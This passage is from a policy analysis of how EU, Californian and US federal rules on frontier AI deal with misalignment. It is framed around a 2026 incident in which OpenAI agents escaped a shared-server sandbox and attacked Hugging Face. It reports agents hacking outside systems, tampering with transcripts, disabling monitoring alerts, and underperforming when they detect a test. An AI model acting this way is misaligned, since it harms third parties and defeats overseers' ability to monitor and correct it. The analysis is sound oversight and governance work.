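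The transitional rules may matter more for misalignment. A system already on the market when its deadline arrives does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until its provider significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using hiring software first sold in November 2027 without these safeguards. If the software started ranking applicants on a different basis in 2028, that alone would probably not bring it under the rules, because its design would not have changed.

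## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

Lawmakers took a different approach to danger in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, where a developer's duties depend mainly on how capable its model is, regardless of its intended use. The code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out the strictest of these duties. It lists misalignment as a source of risk and treats an AI model as a possible insider threat. However, some of its safeguards still work best when the model cooperates, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company is only testing.

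### Systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 3 of the Act defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for instance through products that other companies build on one model.

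Lawmakers presumed that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement published with the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

This approach avoids a gap in the high-risk rules, because the developer of an advanced model has the same duties whether an agent built on it ranks job applicants or runs a company's servers.

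The systemic risks described in Recital 110 include models copying themselves or training other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley declaration. According to the recital, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own, so developers needed more specific guidance.

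### The code's legal standing

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code offers one way to meet these requirements. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with feedback from companies and civil society. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments that range from identifying risks to reporting incidents.

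Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. A company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, could still find a signatory in breach.

### Misalignment as a listed risk

Signatories assess a model in four steps. They identify the systemic risks it could create, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatories add safeguards and start again. In the first step, every signatory must include four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which a company must consider even if its managers find it far-fetched.

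Appendix 1.3.2 of the code lists model tendencies that could lead to systemic risks. The first is "misalignment with human intent". Others include harmful resistance to goal modification, power-seeking, "colluding" with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. A separate list of capabilities includes evading human oversight and recognising an evaluation.

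Much of this fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although the lists predate the attack by a year. OpenAI had therefore agreed to consider this kind of behaviour well before it happened. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI has no equivalent entry.

### Testing a model that may deceive its testers

The code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise this risk. They might give the model more computing time and better tools, or fine-tune it (train it a little further), to bring out abilities it would not otherwise show. Their tests must also match the conditions in which they expect people to use the model. Independent evaluators must normally also test it, and testers should have access to its chain of thought and internal activity where appropriate.

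These rules are much better suited to dealing with a misaligned model than the testing requirements for high-risk systems, which rely on metrics fixed in advance. However, the suggested methods work better against some kinds of deception than others. Extra computing time makes it harder for a model to hide its capabilities, but it does not show how the model will behave when it believes nobody is watching.

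Two other requirements help with that problem. Signatories must run open-ended tests to look for unexpected behaviour, and they must monitor the model after release. Samwald and colleagues suggest, for example, that developers monitor chains of thought that are hidden from outsiders. This might expose a model that behaves well only in tests, provided its reasons appear in the chain of thought.

Thorough testing also creates a danger. To learn the most a model can do, evaluators may need the version with the fewest safeguards, which is roughly what OpenAI was testing in July. Signatories must secure evaluations that use such versions, but the drafters wrote this requirement to address risks to the model's own security. A company could protect its model against theft and still leave it able to reach other people's servers.

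### AI models as insider threats

The code's glossary counts "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources as insider threats. Companies usually think of an insider threat as a disgruntled employee or a spy. This broader definition is close to Google DeepMind's second line of defence, and it is the code's clearest departure from the controllability assumption.

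The detailed measures in Appendix 4.4 are less impressive. The drafters list four:

- background checks on staff who could gain access to unreleased models
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems
- checks for signs that someone or something has tampered with training data

A developer cannot run a background check on a model, and staff training mostly helps people notice suspicious colleagues, unless it also covers suspicious models. Signatories check their defences against insiders with "periodic personnel integrity testing", which tests employees. The list has no equivalent for AI insiders, although signatories must also have people periodically try to breach their security.

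### What a sandbox protects

Most of the protection against an AI insider therefore comes from sandboxes. Unlike the stop buttons in the high-risk rules, a well-built sandbox does not need the model's cooperation. But the developer has to build it well and keep it that way as models improve. OpenAI's sandboxes all shared one package server, so a developer with the same setup could have formally met the sandbox requirement and still suffered the same escape.

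The code's security commitment is also narrow. It addresses the risks of unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, including "self-exfiltration", in which a model obtains or transfers its own weights (the numbers produced by training that define the model). In July the main victim was another company. A model whose weights stay secure can still cause great harm if it can send commands to outside systems.

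A separate commitment covers harm to outsiders and requires safety measures to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Both of the code's examples of such pressure are things people do to models: jailbreaking, in which a user prompts a model to ignore its restrictions, and hostile fine-tuning. Defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards appear only at the end of a list of optional examples, among "emerging" techniques.

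The AI Office could still demand more. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to keep up with the state of the art and to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. After July 2026, a signatory would struggle to argue that sandboxes with a shared route to the internet met that standard.

### The shortcut for similar models

Developers release many models that differ only slightly from earlier ones, and repeating every test for each one would waste money and expert attention. Appendix 2 therefore lets a signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory can then skip some duties, including independent evaluation of the new model.

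A model must meet three conditions for each systemic risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible differences. There must also be no known difference between the two models, including in their tendencies, that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

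Suppose a developer makes a cheaper version of an existing model. It scores slightly lower on every hacking benchmark, but its training happened to reward cheating, so it is more inclined to break rules when it gets stuck. The benchmarks measure what the model can do, so they don't detect this change. The developer hasn't noticed it either, so no difference is "known", and the new model could go on sale without testing by an independent evaluator. This is a realistic worry because OpenAI noticed a similar change in one of its own training runs only after the attack.

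A deceptive model could also qualify by underperforming on the benchmarks. The drafters partly anticipated this, since signatories must run the benchmarks under the code's general rules for evaluations, including its rules on deception. It is uncertain how well a quick benchmark can meet those rules.

The shortcut is sensibly closed to any model that is clearly more capable than its predecessor, so it should not apply to most new frontier models. However, it treats lower capability as good evidence of safety, even though a less capable model may be less well aligned. The code also allows a slow response if a reference model turns out not to be safe, giving the signatory six months to find another or bring the new model under the full rules.

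### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and they judge this themselves. Each company sets its own tiers of risk, explains what it will do when a model reaches each tier, and justifies why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards fail, including by being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

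The tiers must depend on a model's capabilities, and companies can choose whether to consider its tendencies too. This seems odd for loss of control, since the July agents were dangerous because of both their tendencies and their capabilities. OpenAI also found after the attack that the same model can be far less inclined to break into systems under the conditions that customers get.

There is still a good argument for basing tiers on capability. A developer that strictly contains any model able to break into a well-defended company does not need to know whether the model would try to. If tests of a model's tendencies are easy to fool, ignoring reassuring results may be the safest policy. The argument works only if the containment could hold a hostile model and the capability tests are accurate.

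The larger problem is that the company deciding whether a risk is acceptable also stands to profit from the model. The AI Office receives a report of the company's reasoning, but the office does not approve the model in advance. The report is due by release, though a company acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the full one up to 15 working days after release.

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raised this weakness in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, objecting that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to develop the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results. Independent checks would help most with loss of control, where a company may sincerely believe its model is safe because the model has misled it.

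### Reporting the attack on Hugging Face

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Under the code, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report analysing its causes within 60 days after that.

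The five-day rule in Measure 9.3 fits the July attack well. It expressly covers cyberattacks, whether or not anyone ordered them. The five days start when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which would put the deadline at 25 July. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

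Counting the reporting deadline from that point is reasonable, because a company cannot report something it does not know about, but it gives a developer with poor monitoring more time. The drafters tried to limit this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, for example in police reports, the media and incident databases. Hugging Face's public account did not name OpenAI, so reading it would have given OpenAI only a hint.

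The reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The code does not require a developer to warn the victim, who may need the information most urgently. In July this made little difference because Hugging Face had already locked the agents out.

Signatories must name managers responsible for handling serious incidents and must restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary, which goes further than NIST's voluntary procedures. But withdrawing a product from customers does not affect a prototype that only the developer's staff use. To address such a prototype, the AI Office would have to rely on the rule that a company may continue to develop or use a model only while the risks are acceptable. The code sets deadlines for telling regulators about an incident but none for containing a model that is still running.

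### Does the Act cover a model under test?

All of these duties depend on the Act, which does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that have not been placed on the market. MLex (2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and legal experts about what this exemption means when a model escapes from a test. Most of the agents in the July attack were copies of a prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

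On a narrow reading, the Act does not cover prototypes. Zhang Ying sets out this argument in a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Under these definitions, the duties to test a model, secure it and report incidents seem to begin only when it is released.

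Supporters of a broader reading can point out that the exemption does not cover testing in the real world, and the agents affected real systems. But OpenAI intended the test to stay in a closed environment, and an accident is not obviously a kind of testing. Supporters could instead focus on what OpenAI did before the agents escaped. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

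The code gives the broader reading some support. Signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including "development that occurs before and after" its release. But this wording seems to refer to a model that the company will eventually release, and because the code is voluntary, it cannot extend the law it is based on.

The best argument for applying the Act to the July attack is that it involved a model OpenAI had already released, GPT-5.6 Sol. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that this was one of the two models the agents ran on. The code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were a small minority of the agents, which may matter when deciding how much of the harm to attribute to it, but the reporting duty covers a model that contributes to a breach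 indirectly.

That argument would not work if every agent in a future attack were an unreleased prototype. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. On the narrow reading, a company could have fewer duties for its most capable model just by keeping it for its own use. This would be a strange result for rules based on capability, so lawmakers have good reason to clarify the exemption instead of waiting for a court to do so.

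### The incidents OpenAI did not report

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about everything its agents had done. In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI had also not reported that its agents had turned a German-language website into a message board.

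Whether OpenAI broke any rule depends on how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported, which the Act leaves unclear. If the agents only downloaded public files from RubyGems, there may have been no breach to report. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, the attempt would probably be what the code calls a "near miss", meaning a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must take near misses into account when they reassess a model, but they do not have to report one on its own.

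That is a significant gap for addressing misalignment. An agent's failed attack may reveal as much about its goals as a successful one, and it gives regulators a chance to act before anyone is harmed. If OpenAI had recognised and reported in May that its agents were reaching the internet and probing outside systems, the AI Office could have asked questions two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Companies run enormous numbers of agents and might overwhelm a small regulator with trivial reports, but limiting the duty to attempts on other organisations' systems would reduce that problem.

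The Commission had warned developers earlier in September to take incident reporting seriously. In the week of the RubyGems story, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. It can now demand access to models and investigate companies, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The experts who led the code's drafting had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit alone.

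The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). These went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In October, Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that one question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. This question bears directly on the code's reliance on sandboxes.

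OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about their own incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked, as Uuk notes, about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters well beyond these two cases because much of the code's protection against deception depends on being able to follow a model's reasoning.

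On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to decide how broadly the research exemption applies, and the companies could challenge that decision in court.

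## California's SB 53 and other US frontier AI laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so its first binding rules for frontier models came from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It lists a model evading its developer's control among the possible sources of catastrophe. Yet a state official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, because most incidents become reportable only after they cause serious harm. New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident. By December 2026, three stricter proposals were before Congress.

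### What developers must do

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including that of affiliated companies. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the law's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from internal use, including those from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

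That last requirement is unusually direct, but the company decides how demanding its framework will be. The state legislature's own analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill set no particular standards. A company that published a weak framework and followed it faithfully would comply. (What companies have actually promised is a subject of its own.)

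Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. It must also state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the duty clearly covers models a company has not released. Whether the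 EU's AI Act covers them too is still disputed.

No provision requires a developer to contain an out-of-control system or to warn its victims. The framework must describe how the developer would respond to an incident, but the developer again decides what that response is.

### Evading control as a source of catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

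- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The clause on evading control applies even when no hacker, terrorist or careless customer is involved, so SB 53 plainly covers threats that come from the system itself. The clause on cyberattacks is almost as important, because it depends on whether a human was supervising the model. Prosecutors and regulators would not have to find a person who ordered the attack.

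The legislators had read about the alignment problem before they voted. The Assembly committee's analysis described a system that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. It also described an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied its code onto the computer meant for its successor. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed about how much such behaviour mattered outside the laboratory.

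Under SB 53's thresholds, misalignment counts as a catastrophic risk only when it could contribute to mass casualties or enormous losses. This limit is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but it causes a problem because California used the same definition to decide which incidents companies must report.

### The July attack and the four kinds of incident

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident occurs when:

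1. someone or something accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person is killed or injured as a result
2. a catastrophic risk, as defined above, comes true and does harm
3. people lose control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury"
4. a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, provided that this shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe and does not happen in a test "designed to elicit this behavior"

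According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. Soon after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, they checked whether the attack met the definition.

The first kind does not apply because nobody was physically hurt. The injury requirement would also exclude much worse cases. If a model copied its own weights to a server abroad, its developer would not have to report this under the first definition until somebody was injured as a result.

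The attack looks more like the second kind, since agents that had escaped their developer's sandbox carried out a cyberattack without human supervision. Their actions fit two of the three types of conduct behind a catastrophic risk. But the harm must also be catastrophic, and the damage to Hugging Face was far less than a billion dollars.

The third kind depends on the meaning of "loss of control," which SB 53 does not define. That makes no difference here, because the definition is not met without a death or an injury, however broadly one reads the term.

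Only the fourth kind can apply when no one has been harmed. It has several elements, and the attack must satisfy all of them.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met the element of deceiving the developer, but nothing public in July showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence is stronger now because the outside investigators later found clear signs that agents had tampered with some of their own transcripts.

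It is harder than it looks to judge whether the agents used deception to subvert controls or monitoring. They got around a real control when they broke out of the sandbox, but they did that by hacking, not by deceiving anyone. Much of their deception targeted a check that did not exist. The altered transcripts are better evidence, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see, so the answer may depend on whether trying to subvert monitoring is enough.

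SB 53 has an exclusion for tests designed to elicit "this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the exclusion expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording supports them. "This behavior" refers to deception, while ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of a specified target. The broader reading would also exclude deception that developers discover while testing a model for something else, which would be odd because they are especially likely to catch it then.

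Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the most difficult element to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties. Hundreds of agents cooperating on an unauthorised cyberattack does seem to be evidence of increased risk, but the law does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase. On a strict reading, the deception itself has to demonstrate the increase, and the altered transcripts that the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

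Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Snow's conclusion was defensible because of the last element, but he gave it 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full reports, when much less was known about the agents' attempts at deception.

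A later finding may fit the fourth definition better. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively, the only element still in serious doubt would be increased risk.

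### Naming a risk without hearing about it

SB 53 names misalignment, but it leaves officials to learn of it only after somebody is hurt, or after a developer has evidence of both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong. An incident report is supposed to prompt an investigation, and until someone has investigated, nobody may know whether the incident involved deception or points to a wider danger.

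The developer is also the first to judge whether its own incident must be reported. A company could honestly and reasonably decide in July that it had nothing to report, but a less honest company could use the same discretion to avoid reporting almost anything short of an injury.

The gap did little damage in this case because OpenAI announced its involvement a day after making the connection, well within California's 15-day deadline and in more detail than the state's short form requires. Cases where a company prefers to stay silent are harder. KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knew how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to mention it.

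The quarterly summaries of internal risk don't fully fill this gap, because they cover only assessments that a company has decided to make. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report their assessments gives them a reason to assess less, or less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the assessments. They are also puzzled that some state laws limit officials' ability to share these summaries. A summary describing a model that evades its monitors could matter to national security, but an emergency services office may lack both the expertise to assess it and the authority to act.

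### How the injury requirement got in

The high threshold was partly a political compromise. State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. OpenAI and other large companies opposed it, and eight members of Congress from California told Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security.

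Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year. To win over opponents, legislators limited several kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", as the Assembly committee recorded. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and withheld companies' assessments of internal risk from the public.

The case for caution was stronger then. The committee described an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early on thin evidence might produce useless rules, but waiting for strong evidence might leave society unprepared. An injury requirement resolves this badly because it keeps officials from receiving some of the evidence that would help them decide whether to act.

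Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. His claim is hard to test because SB 1047 never took effect. Its yearly audits might have led someone to look at the package server that connected OpenAI's sandboxes. Its kill switch requirement would probably have mattered less, since OpenAI's staff could have stopped the suspicious run in June and saw no need to.

### Pressure for a stricter law

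Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks. On 21 August OpenAI, which backed SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, asked California to make the law stricter. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training or evaluation. It would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

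This definition would be an improvement. It requires neither an injury nor proof of deception, so it would easily cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" would extend it to some failed attempts. But it protects only outsiders' confidential information. It would exclude the agents' break-in at OpenAI's own research cluster, which is just as informative about misalignment. It might also exclude agents that took over a public website without obtaining anything confidential.

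OpenAI made its request near the end of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a broader package that state lawmakers introduced on 7 December. The package would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, create safety standards, strengthen human oversight and require emergency shutdown plans. The shutdown plans would revive part of what SB 1047 was meant to do. Their value against a misaligned system would depend on whether companies had to show that the plans work when the system resists.

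### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. He alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. These claims do not need SB 53 or depend on whether the July attack was a critical safety incident.

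In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This sounds like the fourth kind of incident, but it is consistent with Snow's view, because a model can be deceptive without demonstrating an increased risk of catastrophe. Still, one state office is suing over behaviour that another did not think the company had to report.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. If the figures are right, state investigators learned far more by demanding information about OpenAI's tests than the company had told the public, though they could demand it only because they already knew what to ask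 about.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson pointed to the company's detailed published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Punishing only the company with the most published evidence against it could discourage others from publishing. But a company is still responsible for guarding against a hazard that is common in its industry, particularly after it has received warnings.

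Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The orders may matter most because they could in effect impose safeguards on OpenAI that SB 53 does not require of anyone, although they would bind only one company and come long after the incident.

### Three proposals in Congress

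In September a coalition of campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. By December lawmakers had produced three serious proposals, none of which has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

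The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill led by Republican Jay Obernolte. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by the size of the developer. It was also meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

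Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, hold models to government standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

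Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act most clearly treats the AI system itself as a possible threat, because its liability rule covers what models do without anyone intending it. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could seek compensation without showing that a person had ordered the attack. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while "their own models break out of test environments". The other two bills would let the government block a dangerous model, which should cover misalignment as long as an evaluation can detect it.

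A government order to withhold a model does not rely on the model's cooperation, so all three bills handle a system that works against its safeguards better than a rule requiring an off switch would. The SAFE AI Act goes further, because NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would address the danger that misaligned models might help build their successors with nobody able to check the work.

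A system that behaves differently when tested could pass under the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, because all three depend on evaluations. The first two would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would have government staff do the testing. Evaluators based inside a company might have an advantage if they could follow a model through training. A visiting evaluator who saw only OpenAI's finished prototype would have had little chance of discovering that its training had rewarded cheating.

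The MONITOR Act relies mainly on approval before release, which would not stop a company from using a dangerous prototype it never intended to sell. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal deployment as well. That fits the July attack much better, although the problem began in training. The attack took place during an evaluation, so evaluators would also have to secure their own tests.

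The SAFE AI Act is again the strongest on what must happen once control has failed, because it would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model. Jacobs's office describes this as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. A power to block a release does nothing about agents already running inside a company. An emergency order works only if someone tells the government in time, so the definition of a reportable incident could matter as much as the power to halt a model. If Congress copied California's definition, officials could have the authority to stop the next attack but not receive a report that would prompt them to use it.

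The SAFE AI Act's timing is also a serious problem. Its emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. The executive branch is moving faster on audits. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

All three bills would let states keep stronger laws. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would instead have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress passes any of the current bills, California could still lower its own reporting threshold.

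### Would wider reporting discourage testing?

Companies have two main objections to broader duties. The first is cost. OpenAI has acknowledged that its new security measures for training and evaluation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said OpenAI's proposals could form a "moat" protecting it from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs.

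This objection is fair when applied to compulsory monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, but weak when applied to reporting, because a report under SB 53 can be a few sentences long. The law also exempts every developer below its computing threshold, and most small companies already can't train a model above it. Kimura accepted that the new protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI.

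The second objection is more serious. If every alarming test result leads to a report, and perhaps a lawsuit, a company can protect itself by running fewer tests or not looking closely at the results. Regulators would then receive fewer reports and might mistake this for better safety.

Arnold and Llerena's answer is to require a minimum amount of testing, so that a company gains nothing by not looking for problems. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that nobody is punished for uncovering a problem, and replace some urgent deadlines with regular reporting. After a serious incident, a developer could send a brief notice at once and the details after bringing the system under control. A broad range of events could trigger the brief notice, with detailed disclosures still limited to a narrow range.

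The reply is persuasive for incidents that harm outsiders. A company that accidentally breaks into someone else's servers should have to report it, even if it was running a safety test. The reply is weaker for misbehaviour that stays inside a sandbox, because evaluators may provoke it many times a day and researchers need to be free to study it. SB 53 already excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit. A wider law could keep that exception but require a report whenever a model gets out of its sandbox, even if no one is harmed.

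## The safety frameworks of AI companies

Under California's SB 53, large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they choose what to put in them. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, two years before the law passed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, reports that another 11 companies have since adopted similar ones. The original design works best against people who might misuse a model. Companies have since paid more attention to misalignment, but their promises about it are weaker.

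### If-then commitments

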